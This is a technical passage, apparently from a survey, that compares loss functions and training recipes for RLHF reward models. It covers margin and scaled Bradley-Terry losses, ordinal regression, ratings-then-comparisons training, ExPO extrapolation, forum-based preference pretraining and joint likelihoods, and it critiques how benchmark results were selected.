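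Afsharrad and colleagues object to both losses on principle, because neither follows from any account of how people choose a strength label. Their alternative is ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. The model learns a set of thresholds on the score gap along with the scores, and each label corresponds to the interval between two thresholds. The chance of a label whose interval runs from $\zeta_k$ to $\zeta_{k+1}$ is

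$$P(\text{label } k) = \sigma(\zeta_{k+1}-d) - \sigma(\zeta_k-d).$$

Suppose the thresholds for "slightly better", "better" and "much better" were 0.5, 1.5 and 3. A gap of 2 would then give these labels chances of 20%, 35% and 27%, with the rest going to a tie or to the other answer. If the annotator chose "slightly better", training would narrow the gap, whereas the three BT losses can only widen it.

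Afsharrad and colleagues describe the results as consistently competitive or better. The best version of their method, which uses the same thresholds in both directions, had the highest average in three of six cases on RewardBench and four of six on RM-Bench. These results are good, but on RewardBench this version beat Scaled BT in only three of the six cases.

In a comparison on one model, the ordinal method made 282 errors on RewardBench and Regular BT made 433. The average score gap in those errors was also smaller, at 0.50 against 3.83. Some of that difference may reflect a smaller score scale, since the ordinal method penalises large thresholds and so tends to keep all the scores close together. In another test, the researchers shifted strength labels by one level. Even when they shifted every label, the RewardBench average stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the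 original labels. They attribute this to the learned thresholds absorbing the error. The result also suggests that the exact strength label adds little to ranking accuracy.

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) provide indirect evidence on the same question. They tested 31 leading open reward models on seven benchmarks and singled out a group built on Gemma-2-27B by different developers, several of whom had modified the loss or the architecture. The original Skywork model had the highest average across the seven benchmarks, ahead of every variant with a modified loss. Another Gemma model, LDL-Reward, beat it on RewardBench (95.0 to 94.3) but had a slightly lower average (71.0 to 71.2).

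This survey compares finished models that also differ in data and training, so it can't isolate the effect of the loss, and the researchers limit their claim to this one family of models. Their own models help show how large the differences between losses are relative to other differences between models. They used only the Regular BT loss, on 26 million carefully selected pairs, and their 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8. The best earlier open model in their results, INF-ORM, has 70 billion parameters and used the 1, 3 and 10 weights, and it averaged 73.8. That 12-point difference is more than twice the largest gap between Margin and Scaled BT in the table above.

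### Does "much better" mean the same thing to everyone?

Margin and Scaled BT both treat a strength label as the same size of preference, whoever assigned it. But one annotator may use "much better" for any factual error while another reserves it for severe failures, so the same label can stand for different gaps in quality. Combining datasets makes this worse because their scales differ. HelpSteer2 has three levels of strength, other datasets have two, and UltraFeedback has differences between scores on a ten-point scale. With Scaled BT, the conversion to a common $m$ also determines how much weight each dataset gets in training.

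Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, avoid the conversion by using only the order of strengths within a group of similar cases, such as the comparisons made by one annotator. The method works as follows:

1. Sort the comparisons in a group from strongest to weakest preference.
2. Add an imaginary item with a fixed score of 0 at the bottom.
3. Train the reward model to make this ranking likely, treating each comparison's score gap as its strength.

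For two comparisons, with gap $d_1$ for the stronger preference and $d_2$ for the weaker, the probability of the ranking is

$$\frac{e^{d_1}}{e^{d_1}+e^{d_2}+1}\cdot\frac{e^{d_2}}{e^{d_2}+1}.$$

The first factor grows when $d_1$ is larger than both $d_2$ and 0, and the second is $\sigma(d_2)$. The model therefore learns that both preferred answers should win and that the first should win by more, without anyone specifying how much more. For a group with only one comparison, the loss reduces to the Regular BT loss, so when datasets are combined, pairs without a strength label can go into the same training run.

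The researchers tested the method on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared answers and four people judged each pair. They trained each version 30 times with different random seeds and data splits, which makes this much the most careful experiment of its kind. They tried three signals of strength:

- The strength that annotators stated (slight or clear), ranked within each annotator's own comparisons, improved on Regular BT by 0.6 points on RewardBench 2. This could easily be chance (p = 0.414).
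- Agreement among the four annotators, ranked across the whole dataset, improved the score by 3.0 points. It also matched Regular BT's final score with about 30% fewer pairs.
- Response time, on the theory that people decide faster when the difference is large, did poorly. The MultiPref annotators also had to fill in other fields, which may have hidden any effect.

Ranking within annotators should have helped stated strength the most if differences between annotators were the main problem. The small gain for stated strength suggests that each annotator's reports are noisy even on their own scale. However, the test was hard for this signal because it had only two levels, one more common than the other, so the method could form few useful rankings.

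Agreement between annotators may also explain as much of Scaled BT's gain on HelpSteer2 as preference strength does. HelpSteer2's strength label averages the three closest annotators' ratings, so a 3 requires at least two of them to choose "much better" and the third at least "better". A high $m$ therefore means both a strong preference and close agreement. Wang and colleagues didn't separate the two effects. Weighting each pair by how many annotators agreed, and ignoring the strength they chose, would separate them.

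### Equal accuracy, different scores

Lin, Wei and colleagues approached strength through soft targets. A soft target replaces the certainty that the winner is better with a probability $t$, such as 0.95. For ordinary BT the slope then becomes $\sigma(d)-t$, so training stops widening the gap once the model's own probability reaches the target. In *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2026), they combined such targets with five training objectives:

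- BT, the ordinary loss.
- NormBT, which adjusts each pair's weight for how far apart the network's internal representations of the two answers are.
- BSR, which adds a penalty when the scores in a batch drift away from zero overall.
- APLOT, which subtracts a margin that it calculates from the answers' scores and representations.
- DARM, which adds a task of telling an answer's real prompt from altered versions.

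For each objective, they trained models with ordinary labels and with three arrangements of soft targets. The first arrangement kept each target on its own pair, the second gave every pair from a source the same average target, and the third shuffled the targets among pairs from the same source. With three random seeds, they trained 60 models in total, all built on the small language model DeBERTa-v3-base. The 99,926 training pairs came from several datasets, including UltraFeedback and HelpSteer.

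Accuracy hardly changed with the objective or the targets. With ordinary labels, the five objectives averaged between 73.6% and 74.6% on held-out pairs, and every arrangement of soft targets stayed within one point of its own control. Even shuffling the strengths among pairs made no detectable difference to accuracy.

The score gaps did shrink. Under ordinary BT, the average gap with soft targets on their own pairs was 90% of the gap with ordinary labels, and with shuffled targets it was 82%. The pattern was the same under all five objectives. The targets also affected how much the models' scores changed when the researchers edited an answer's length, tone or agreement with the user. Equal targets reduced these score changes more than soft targets on their own pairs did under BT and APLOT, but less under NormBT.

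This is limited evidence against strength labels. The targets came from a statistical model fitted to the pairs, not from annotators, and they all lay between 0.905 and 0.995. Moving a target within that range changes the slope by at most 0.09, whereas Scaled BT triples it. Lin and colleagues also did not test Margin or Scaled BT. Their results do show that two reward models can rank answers equally well but give quite different scores, which matters because the policy is trained on those scores.

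Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, found a similar mismatch between ranking and results when they trained policies. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Its loss has the same form as BT, and an answer's score depends on how much more probable it is under the policy than under the reference policy. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback with six random seeds and used the differences between the dataset's AI-generated ratings as $m$.

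| DPO loss | Accuracy on held-out pairs | RewardBench | Win rate against regular DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 71.2% | 75.5 | – |
| Margin | 71.9% | 77.5 | 61.3% |
| Scaled | 72.1% | 77.1 | 53.7% |

Both variants improved RewardBench scores by about 2 points and were nearly equal at ranking. But the model trained with margins wrote clearly better answers, as judged by a larger reward model. In a repeat of the experiment with only 5,000 pairs, the scaled loss was more accurate on held-out pairs (64.0% to 61.3%), but the margin loss again had the higher win rate (56.9% to 50.7%).

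The same study also tried asking which of two preferences is stronger, much as ResponseRank does, and using the weaker one's gap as the margin for the stronger. When GPT-4.1 compared randomly paired preferences this way, the win rate rose to 62.2%, though RewardBench scores stayed about the same. Another version reached 80% accuracy on held-out pairs, but it did equally well with random strength labels, so the gain seems to come from how it selected the pairs and not from information about strength.

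It is unclear how much of the advantage of margins carries over to RLHF with a reward model. In DPO, a loss that keeps widening already sufficient gaps also keeps changing the policy, while in a reward model it only spreads the scores further apart. Wang and colleagues also compared all three losses in DPO on HelpSteer2. The differences were within error on two of the three tests, and Scaled was slightly ahead on the third. None of these studies used reinforcement learning to train language models against two reward models that differed only in whether they were trained with Margin or Scaled BT.

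## What is gained by starting from a model trained on ratings?

The regression model and the best BT model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* scored 93.0 and 92.7 on RewardBench. Wang and colleagues then trained one model on ratings and then on comparisons, and it scored 93.7. They attribute the gain to complementary information in the two kinds of label, but extra training or a better starting point could also have caused it.

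### Ratings first, then comparisons

The recipe has two stages:

1. Train Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on the helpfulness ratings with squared error, for two passes over the data.
2. Use the resulting weights as the initialisation, switch to a BT loss, and train on the 6,766 cleaned comparisons for one pass.

The second stage is short, with one pass taking about 53 updates at a batch size of 128 pairs. All three BT losses did best at a learning rate of 1e-6, compared with 2e-6 or 3e-6 when training started from the base model. Because 1e-6 was the lowest of the three rates tested, an even lower one might have done better.

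Wang and colleagues chose this order because a base model has a high loss when BT training begins, whereas a regression model already tends to give better answers higher scores. The BT loss depends only on gaps between scores, so it can start from scores between 0 and 4 without any conversion. These are the RewardBench results:

| Model | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
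| Stage one only (ratings) | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Then Regular BT | 92.7 | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
| Then Margin BT | 93.0 | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| Then Scaled BT | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

Each loss scored 1.0 to 1.5 points higher when training started from the ratings-trained model rather than the base model. This suggests the ratings are very useful, but testing whether the datasets are complementary requires a comparison with the 93.0 achieved by training on ratings alone. Only Scaled BT beat that score. A developer using Regular or Margin BT would have done as well or better without collecting the comparisons.

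The slopes of the three losses give some idea of what the second stage does. Suppose the regression model has learned the ratings perfectly, so that the gap between two scores equals the gap between the two ratings. Each type of pair then pulls on the gap with this force at the start of stage two:

| Pair | Regular BT | Margin BT | Scaled BT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ratings, "slightly better" | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
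| Ratings 1 apart, "slightly better" | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Ratings 3 apart, "much better" | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

Under Regular and Scaled BT, pairs with equal ratings have the strongest effect on training, and these are the pairs where comparisons can add information to the ratings. Under Margin BT, pairs whose ratings and comparisons already agree continue to have a strong effect. This could explain why Scaled BT did better than Margin BT, but not why Regular BT did worst, since Regular BT concentrates on equally rated pairs even more than Scaled BT does.

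### What the control runs rule out

Wang and colleagues ran several variations on the Scaled BT recipe, with a similar search over learning rates and checkpoints for each.

| Change to the recipe | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| None | 93.7 |
| Stage two uses ratings converted into pairs | 92.9 |
| Reverse order, comparisons before ratings | 92.2 |
| Prompts that overlap with RewardBench removed | 93.3 |
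| Pairs with widely spread annotations kept | 92.7 |
| The same, and all annotations used instead of the closest three | 92.3 |

The run with converted ratings is the most important because its second stage adds no information beyond the ratings. If extra training or finishing with a BT loss had caused the gain, this model should have improved too, but it ended slightly below where it started.

The category scores make this control a little less convincing. The model matched the stage-one model on chat (97.2), hard chat (84.2) and safety (94.6), and scored 0.2 points lower on reasoning. The second stage therefore hardly changed how it ranked answers, which makes sense because the model had already learned these labels. So the run shows what happens when further training changes very little, and a fairer control would change the model as much as the real comparisons did.

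The real pairs also differ from the converted ones because NVIDIA had removed comparisons on which annotators disagreed. Without the spread filter, the second stage lowered the model's score to 92.7, below both its starting point and the run with converted ratings. With all annotations included as well, the score fell to 92.3. So the annotators' comparisons beat converted ratings only after NVIDIA had selected the pairs on which people agreed. The gain might come from that selection, or from having a second round of human judgements to average with the first. Another set of ratings on the same answers, cleaned just as strictly, might have produced the same gain.

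The reverse order gave 92.2, lower than training on either label alone. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch of scales. BT scores can run from about −35 to 5, while helpfulness ratings run from 0 to 4, so the regression stage begins with large errors. An answer with a score of −15 and a rating of 2 has a squared error of 289, compared with 4 for a model that gives every answer a score of 0. This explanation is plausible, but the range they cite comes from their final model, which had started from ratings. The reverse run started from a different BT model.

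If the explanation is right, the reverse run is weak evidence about what information ratings add. A developer could fix the mismatch by fitting a straight line from BT scores to ratings or by replacing the last layer before the regression stage. Wang and colleagues did neither, so their result shows that the order matters for this recipe, but ratings might still improve a BT model after a simple rescaling.

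The maintainers of RewardBench told NVIDIA that 42 prompts in its dataset shared a run of at least seven words with a benchmark prompt. Many of these matches came from stock openings such as "I want you to act as a novelist", and the answers were different. To check for contamination, Wang and colleagues retrained without the 42 prompts. The retrained model scored 93.3, and they concluded that the overlap had a minimal effect.

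However, a fall of 0.4 points is more than half of the recipe's 0.7-point gain over the ratings-only model, and the removed prompts were only about 0.4% of the data. Those few prompts may have had an unusually large effect on the benchmark score, but it seems much more likely that scores vary by a few tenths of a point between runs by chance. If so, this run is the closest thing in the study to a repeat of the main experiment, and it beat the ratings-only model by 0.3 points.

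### How much weight can 0.7 points bear?

The gain is small when counted in individual prompts. From stage one to stage two, the Scaled BT model got 3 more of RewardBench's 358 ordinary chat prompts right, 7 more of the 456 hard chat prompts and 2 fewer of the 740 safety prompts. In reasoning, where the benchmark gives mathematics extra weight, the improvement is between 8 and 18 prompts. Altogether, training on the comparisons added about 20 correct rankings out of 2,985.

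Each RewardBench score has a sampling error of roughly half a point. If the two models' errors were independent, the difference between their scores would have a sampling error of about 0.7 points, as large as the gain itself. But both models judged the same prompts and one was trained starting from the other, so they must share many errors, which makes the sampling error of the difference smaller. If they disagreed on 4% of prompts, for example, it would be about 0.4 points. Wang and colleagues did not publish the number of disagreements, but anyone with both models could count them.

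This calculation covers only the random variation from which prompts are in the benchmark. Training also varies by chance, and the study reports no repeated runs. Each reported score is again the best of about a dozen checkpoints, chosen by their scores on RewardBench itself. If stage two only moved the score at random, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best of twelve independent tries would still average about half a point above the starting score. Checkpoints from the same run are similar to each other, so the real inflation is probably smaller.

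The other runs had the same advantage, though, and most of them gained nothing. Counting the three losses and the variations, the researchers trained seven versions of the second stage from a regression model. These scored 92.3, 92.7, 92.7, 92.9, 93.0, 93.3 and 93.7, so selection alone evidently doesn't lift every model by half a point. The two scores above 93.0 both belong to Scaled BT on cleaned comparisons, as one would expect if the effect were real. But there were only seven runs, and one of those two beat the starting model by just 0.3 points.

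A better experiment would not be expensive. Wang and colleagues put the training cost of a BT model at 8 hours on a machine with eight H100 GPUs, after 24 hours for the regression model. Starting from one regression model, five runs with real comparisons and five with a placebo would take 80 hours. With a run-to-run standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between the two averages would have an error of about 0.2 points, small enough to tell a gain of 0.7 from nothing. The design would need three other changes:

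- Choose learning rates and checkpoints on the 352 validation pairs, and look at the benchmark once.
- Use the same 6,766 pairs of answers in both groups, so that the cleaning cannot favour one of them.
- As the placebo, collect new ratings of those answers from as many annotators as made the comparisons.

The last change matters most because, if new ratings raised the score as much as comparisons did, the benefit would come from having more judgements, regardless of their form.

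### ExPO, or going further in the same direction

This reward model's most often cited score is 94.1, which put it first among more than 140 models on the RewardBench leaderboard on 1 October 2024. The last 0.4 points came from ExPO (model extrapolation), which used no data or training. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) developed ExPO for policies in *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*.

ExPO compares a model's weights before and after a stage of training and exaggerates the change. With $\theta_0$ for the weights after the ratings stage and $\theta_1$ for the weights after the comparisons stage, the new weights are

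$$\theta_2 = \theta_0 + \gamma(\theta_1-\theta_0) = \theta_1 + \alpha(\theta_1-\theta_0), \qquad \alpha = \gamma-1.$$

A $\gamma$ of 1 gives back the trained model, and anything above 1 goes past it. NVIDIA's paper gives an "extrapolation factor" of 1.52 without a formula, so it could in principle mean either symbol. The search began at 1.1 and ended at 2.0, which makes sense for $\gamma$, because 1.1 is then a small step beyond the trained model. As values of $\alpha$, the same numbers would start by more than doubling the change and skip all the smaller steps. The factor is therefore almost certainly $\gamma$, and the final model is

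$$\theta_2 = 1.52\,\theta_1 - 0.52\,\theta_0 .$$

A weight that went from 0.200 to 0.210 during the second stage would end up at 0.2152.

The justification is a first-order approximation. If $\omega(\theta)$ measures how good the model is, then for small changes

$$\omega(\theta_0+\gamma\Delta\theta) \approx \omega(\theta_0) + \gamma\,\nabla\omega(\theta_0)\cdot\Delta\theta, \qquad \Delta\theta = \theta_1-\theta_0.$$

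If training improved the model, the last product is positive, and a larger $\gamma$ should improve the model further until the approximation is no longer accurate. Zheng and colleagues argue that preference training changes weights very little. In one 7-billion-parameter model, it changed them about a thirtieth as much as supervised fine-tuning had.

They tested the idea by cutting DPO training short. A policy trained for 20% of the usual steps had a length-corrected win rate of 12.9% against a GPT-4 baseline. Extrapolation with $\alpha = 2.5$ raised this to 21.3%, above the fully trained policy's 17.3%. The fully trained policy gained 2.8 points with $\alpha = 0.3$. When the step was too large, performance collapsed and the policy wrote gibberish or failed to stop. Extrapolation also exaggerates every change made by training, including undesirable ones. It did little for policies trained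 on data biased towards long answers, and in one such case even the smallest step failed to help.

Zheng and colleagues chose $\alpha$ on a separate set of 1,000 instructions. Wang and colleagues first tried ten factors, found 1.6 best, and then tried every hundredth from 1.51 to 1.69. They don't name the test they used, but it appears to have been RewardBench. In all, they picked the best of 28 different models. Two models whose factors differ by 0.01 are almost identical, so their results in the finer search can have differed on only a handful of prompts.

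The category scores also fit the theory poorly. If performance kept changing in a straight line, a factor of 1.52 would add about half of the second stage's change to each category. The overall gain of 0.4 matches this very well, but the categories do not:

| Category | Change in stage two | Expected from ExPO | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | +0.8 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Hard chat | +1.5 | +0.8 | 0.0 |
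| Safety | −0.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Reasoning | +0.9 | +0.5 | +1.4 |

Some of these changes amount to only a few prompts, so any one of them is weak evidence. Still, there is no sign that ExPO extended the particular improvements that came from the comparisons.

In slides from 2025, Wang and colleagues say that regression and BT "can complement each other to reach 94.1". Complementary data could account for that score only up to 93.7. The remaining 0.4 points put the model ahead of the best rival at the time, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which had 93.8.

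### Starting from the votes of internet forums

Using one set of preferences to prepare a model for another is older than HelpSteer2. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, called it preference model pretraining. Human comparisons were expensive, and the researchers wanted reward models to learn more from each one. So they inserted a stage of training on preferences that already existed online:

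- 5.8 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, where the better answer had more votes or the questioner's acceptance.
- 1.1 million pairs of Reddit comments, ranked by votes.
- 1.4 million pairs of Wikipedia passages before and after an editor reverted suspected vandalism.

They then trained on much smaller datasets about summaries, common sense and ethics. With 500 pairs in the final stage, the forum data clearly helped models with more than about a billion parameters. With 5,000 pairs, it still helped large models, but less. HelpSteer2 has somewhat more, 6,766 comparisons, so a head start would already help less than it would with 500.

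Askell and colleagues also found that the first stage of training can teach a model a ranking that is hard to unlearn. In the plain version, the model learned to score the better text of each pair above the worse one. In another version, the researchers turned each pair into two new ones. The better text labelled "good" had to score above the same text labelled "bad", and the worse text labelled "bad" had to score above the same text labelled "good". The model thus learned to tell good from bad without ranking different texts against each other. This version was 5 points more accurate than the plain one after final training on 500 pairs, and 2 points more accurate after 5,000.

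Their explanation is that a model which has learned one ranking must "unscramble" it when the next dataset ranks things differently, and an experiment with synthetic data seemed to support this. The problem should be much smaller with HelpSteer2, because its ratings and comparisons cover the same answers and have a correlation of 0.90, so the second stage of training has little to undo.

As a control, the study also pretrained with ordinary language modelling on only the better texts, which gave about the same results as skipping pretraining. The comparison loss alone helped when the final dataset was small, but eventually did worse than no pretraining as that dataset grew. Using both losses helped consistently. So training on more forum posts could not by itself explain the benefit, though the comparison loss also needed the language modelling loss to work well.

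Anthropic used the method for all the reward models in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced the HH-RLHF dataset. It trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on the forum data before training them on the new comparisons.

The largest test of the idea so far is *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), in which the Qwen team at Alibaba trained models of up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million StackExchange pairs. The team first compared three forums by training a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each. Training on StackExchange gave a RewardBench score of 84.4, compared with 77.0 for Reddit and 69.0 for Quora. Training only on pairs from StackExchange's mathematics board gave 83.3, so the subject of the discussions seems to matter less than the quality of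 the voting.

The researchers then trained on three ordinary preference datasets, with and without the forum stage. Averaging their four category scores gives these RewardBench results, which they had adjusted for answer length and formatting:

| Second dataset | Pairs | 7B, without → with | 72B, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 89.3 → 93.0 | 92.9 → 94.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 89.8 → 90.5 | 93.0 → 92.6 |
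| RLHFlow | 800,000 | 91.6 → 92.3 | 93.1 → 93.2 |

Starting from a model trained on ratings helps most when the second dataset is small, as Anthropic had found. For the 72-billion-parameter model, it made hardly any difference on RewardBench when the second dataset had 100,000 pairs or more. But RewardBench scores were already close to the maximum, and the initial training on forum ratings did help on harder tests when UltraFeedback was the second dataset. It raised accuracy on competition mathematics from 72.8% to 78.2%. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) uses the resulting model as a baseline.

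The individual gains show how the datasets complement each other more clearly than the averages do. With HelpSteer2 as the second dataset, the 72-billion-parameter model improved from 60.8% to 69.3% on the code section of RM-Bench and from 69.9% to 77.2% on competition mathematics, but its agreement with ordinary users' preferences rose only from 64.8% to 66.7%. HelpSteer2 is a small, general dataset, while StackExchange is full of technical answers that experts have voted on, so the forum data plausibly helps the model mainly with judging technical correctness. If so, the benefit of combining the two datasets comes from more than the added quantity of data.

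WorldPM doesn't establish whether any gain comes from the votes or from the forum text. The models without the forum stage saw 15 million fewer pairs, and the Qwen team did not train a third group on the same text without the votes. *GRAM* (2025) suggests what such a first stage could look like. Its reward model first learns to write two answers to each prompt, which requires no preference labels, and only then learns to choose between answers. WorldPM's benchmark scores do avoid the selection problem that affects NVIDIA's, because the Qwen team selected its models by their loss on held-out pairs from the second dataset.

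The WorldPM researchers also depart from Anthropic's recipe without acknowledging it. The pairs they describe rank one answer above another by votes, although they say they follow Askell and colleagues' finding that binary preferences transfer better than ranked ones. They also used the BT loss alone, without language modelling. The forum stage still helped on most tests, even before training on 800,000 further pairs, so Anthropic's warnings may not apply to larger models and datasets.

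Finally, the Qwen team trained two 72-billion-parameter reward models on in-house preference data, one with the forum stage and one without, and used each to train a separate policy from the language model QwQ-32B with reinforcement learning. In the team's own evaluations, the policy trained with the forum-stage reward model scored higher on all eight tests, with gains ranging from 1.1 points on open questions to 7.9 on code. NVIDIA also trained policies with its 94.1 model, but not with the ratings-only model from stage one, so nobody has measured how the second stage affects a policy.

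## Can a reward model learn from ratings and comparisons at the same time?

When a developer trains on ratings first and comparisons second, the ratings affect only the initialisation of the second stage, and nothing in that stage stops the model from drifting away from them. The developer can instead train on both kinds of label in one run, but then has to decide how much each should count, since squared error and the BT loss are in different units. These weights can be derived from probability theory if one accepts certain assumptions about how people produce the labels.

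### One reward behind two labels

Suppose every answer has a true reward $r$, and people report on it in two ways. Their comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model. Their ratings $s$ equal $r$ plus a random error from a normal distribution with variance $V$, so the probability density of a rating is proportional to $e^{-(s-r)^2/(2V)}$. If all the errors are independent, the probabilities multiply and their negative logarithms add up, which gives the joint loss

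$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\text{comparisons}} -\log\sigma(r_w-r_l) \;+\; \sum_{\text{ratings}} \frac{(s-r)^2}{2V}.$$

This is the BT loss plus the squared error weighted by $1/(2V)$, so precise ratings count more than noisy ones. A developer can estimate $V$ from how much annotators' ratings of the same answer differ, instead of trying out different weights.

Take two answers, A and B, that both have a rating of 3. An annotator prefers B, and $V$ is 1/2, so ratings are typically off by about 0.7 points. The loss for these three labels is

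$$-\log\sigma(r_B-r_A) + (r_A-3)^2 + (r_B-3)^2 .$$

Shifting both scores by the same amount leaves the first term unchanged, so the ratings alone set the average of the two scores, which is 3. To find the gap $d = r_B-r_A$, we set the slope to zero, which gives $d = \sigma(-d)$ and so $d \approx 0.40$. The best fit is therefore about 2.8 for A and 3.2 for B, with B higher because of the comparison.

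Neither label could do this alone. With only the ratings, both answers would score 3. With only the comparison, the loss would keep falling as the gap widened, and there would be no best fit at all. The size of the gap depends on how noisy the ratings are:

| Variance of ratings, $V$ | Score of A | Score of B | Implied chance that people prefer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.95 | 3.05 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 2.80 | 3.20 | 60% |
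| 2 | 2.48 | 3.52 | 74% |

The two labels can also conflict. If A had a rating of 3 and B a rating of 2, but the annotator preferred B, the best fit with $V = 1/2$ would be 2.7 for A and 2.3 for B. One comparison shrinks A's lead by more than half, but A still scores higher.

Two of the assumptions are doubtful for real data. The loss treats one rating point as one unit of BT score, which implies that 73% of the time, people prefer an answer rated 3 to one rated 2. Annotators have no reason to use the scale that way, but multiplying the gap in the BT term by a learned factor easily fixes this. The independence assumption is harder to fix. In HelpSteer2, the same people rated two answers and then compared them, so someone who misread one answer probably got both the rating and the comparison wrong in the same direction. The joint loss would count that mistake as two pieces of evidence.

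### When is it worth collecting both?

Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, study a more general version of this model, which they call SCoRa. Each item $a$ has a hidden score $\theta_a$, and SCoRa treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item whose score $\theta_0$ it also learns. The probability of a comparison result $r$ between items $b$ and $c$, and of a rating $t$ for item $a$, are

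$$p(r) \propto f(r)\,e^{\,r(\theta_b-\theta_c)}, \qquad p(t) \propto g(t)\,e^{\,t(\theta_a-\theta_0)} .$$

The functions $f$ and $g$ describe the kinds of labels people can give. If $f$ allows only −1 and 1, comparisons follow Bradley-Terry, apart from a factor of 2 in the scale. If $g$ is a standard normal curve, ratings follow a normal distribution around $\theta_a-\theta_0$, so the loss is again the squared error. Other choices of $f$ and $g$ cover likes and dislikes, or comparisons that record preference strength.

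Fageot and colleagues prove that the model has exactly one best fit. They also prove that making a comparison more favourable to one item never narrows that item's lead over the other, and that raising an item's rating never lowers its score relative to $\theta_0$. Finally, they prove that adding, changing or removing one label moves the scores by a limited amount if the labels are bounded. Normally distributed ratings are unbounded, so this last guarantee doesn't cover the squared-error case. All the proofs require scores to be a weighted sum of fixed features. A reward model's features change during training, so training on a comparison could raise the loser's score too.

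Their first simulation showed no benefit from mixing comparisons and ratings. They generated true scores for 100 items and spent a labeling budget entirely on comparisons, entirely on ratings, or half on each. A comparison and a rating counted equally toward the budget. All three splits recovered the scores about equally well at every budget, though comparisons alone did slightly better.

Mixing ratings and comparisons worked better than using either alone after several parts of the experiment changed at once. Comparisons now cost three or eight times as much as ratings. A few items had far higher scores than the rest, and the accuracy measure gave exponentially more weight to errors on high-scoring items. The simulated annotators also rated items first, and the simulation used those ratings to choose mostly promising items for comparison. In the most striking case, with only binary labels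 and items from five known groups, the weighted correlation with the true scores was about 0.6 for either label type alone and over 0.9 for a mix. Any split that gave each type at least 10% of the budget did about equally well.

The need for comparisons to separate the top items is clearest when ratings are binary. Suppose $\theta_0$ is 0 and two items have scores of 5 and 8. Under the binary model, the first gets a dislike about once in 22,000 ratings and the second about once in 9 million, so they would look identical in any realistic number of ratings. In a direct comparison, the better one wins 99.8% of the time.

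This could matter for RLHF, because training pushes the policy toward the highest-scoring answers, where scoring mistakes do the most damage. But the simulation favors the mix in two ways. First, the comparisons-only case had no ratings to guide the choice of pairs, so they were picked at random. Part of the mix's advantage may therefore come from choosing pairs well, which a developer could also do after a first round of comparisons. Second, the largest gains came at the largest budgets. A budget of 100,000 used only for ratings provides 1,000 ratings for each of the 100 items, whereas HelpSteer2 has three to five per answer.

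### Ratings inside DPO

Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, apply the joint likelihood to DPO. They use only the gap between two ratings, not the ratings themselves. If $\hat d$ is the rating gap and $V$ now stands for the variance of that gap, each pair contributes

$$-\log\sigma(d) + \frac{(\hat d-d)^2}{2V},$$

where $d$ is the gap between the scores that DPO gives the two answers. In the case of A and B, this again gives a gap of 0.40, because two independent ratings with a variance of 1/2 each have a gap with a variance of 1. The level is lost, though. Two excellent answers and two terrible ones look the same if their rating gaps match, and Viano and colleagues leave the use of individual ratings to later work.

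Their second method, RDPO, subtracts a multiple of the rating gap from $d$ inside the DPO loss. The resulting loss has the same form as Margin BT, but they derive it from a different objective, in which the policy maximises a weighted sum of the unknown reward and the rating.

The main theoretical result is about how quickly the policy's shortfall against the best policy falls as the number of pairs $N$ grows. For the joint likelihood, leaving out constants and minor factors, the shortfall is at most

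$$\sqrt{\frac{C\,\min\{e^{R}R^2,\; R^2+V\}\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}} .$$

Here $R$ is the largest possible reward, $C$ measures how well the data cover the answers a policy might give, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies, and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. Comparisons alone give the first term in the minimum, and ratings alone give the second. The first term contains an exponential because it is hard to estimate the size of a reward gap from comparisons that the better answer almost always wins. The worse answer wins about once in 21 comparisons when the gap is 3, once in 400 when it is 6, and once in 8,000 when it is 9. Ratings don't have this problem because they measure large gaps as precisely as small ones.

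Since the bound is the smaller of the two terms, it implies that a mix needs about as little data as the better label alone, but not that it needs less. For RDPO with separate sets of ratings and comparisons, Viano and colleagues prove a bound that combines the two errors as $1/(1/E_1+1/E_2)$, which is below both. But this value is at least half of the smaller error, and the bound leaves out constants that could easily be larger than 2.

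The proof for the joint likelihood assumes that rating gaps are normally distributed around the true gap and that ratings and comparisons are independent given the answers. The RDPO bound requires only that errors average out to zero and are rarely extreme. Both proofs assume that one of the candidate policies is the ideal one. The experiments break the independence assumption completely, because they use UltraFeedback comparisons derived from the same ratings as the gaps. Viano and colleagues found that $V = 1/100$ worked best in tuning, and at that setting a comparison between two equally rated answers would open a gap of only 0.005. The experiments can therefore test whether the size of a rating gap (the preference strength) helps beyond knowing the winner.

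Using both ratings and comparisons helped in experiments by Viano and colleagues. They trained three policies with 7 or 8 billion parameters and measured their win rates against GPT-4 on two benchmarks, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. In all six cases, a method that used both kinds of label beat every method that used only one. RDPO was best in three cases, the joint likelihood in two, and RPO, an older method, in one.

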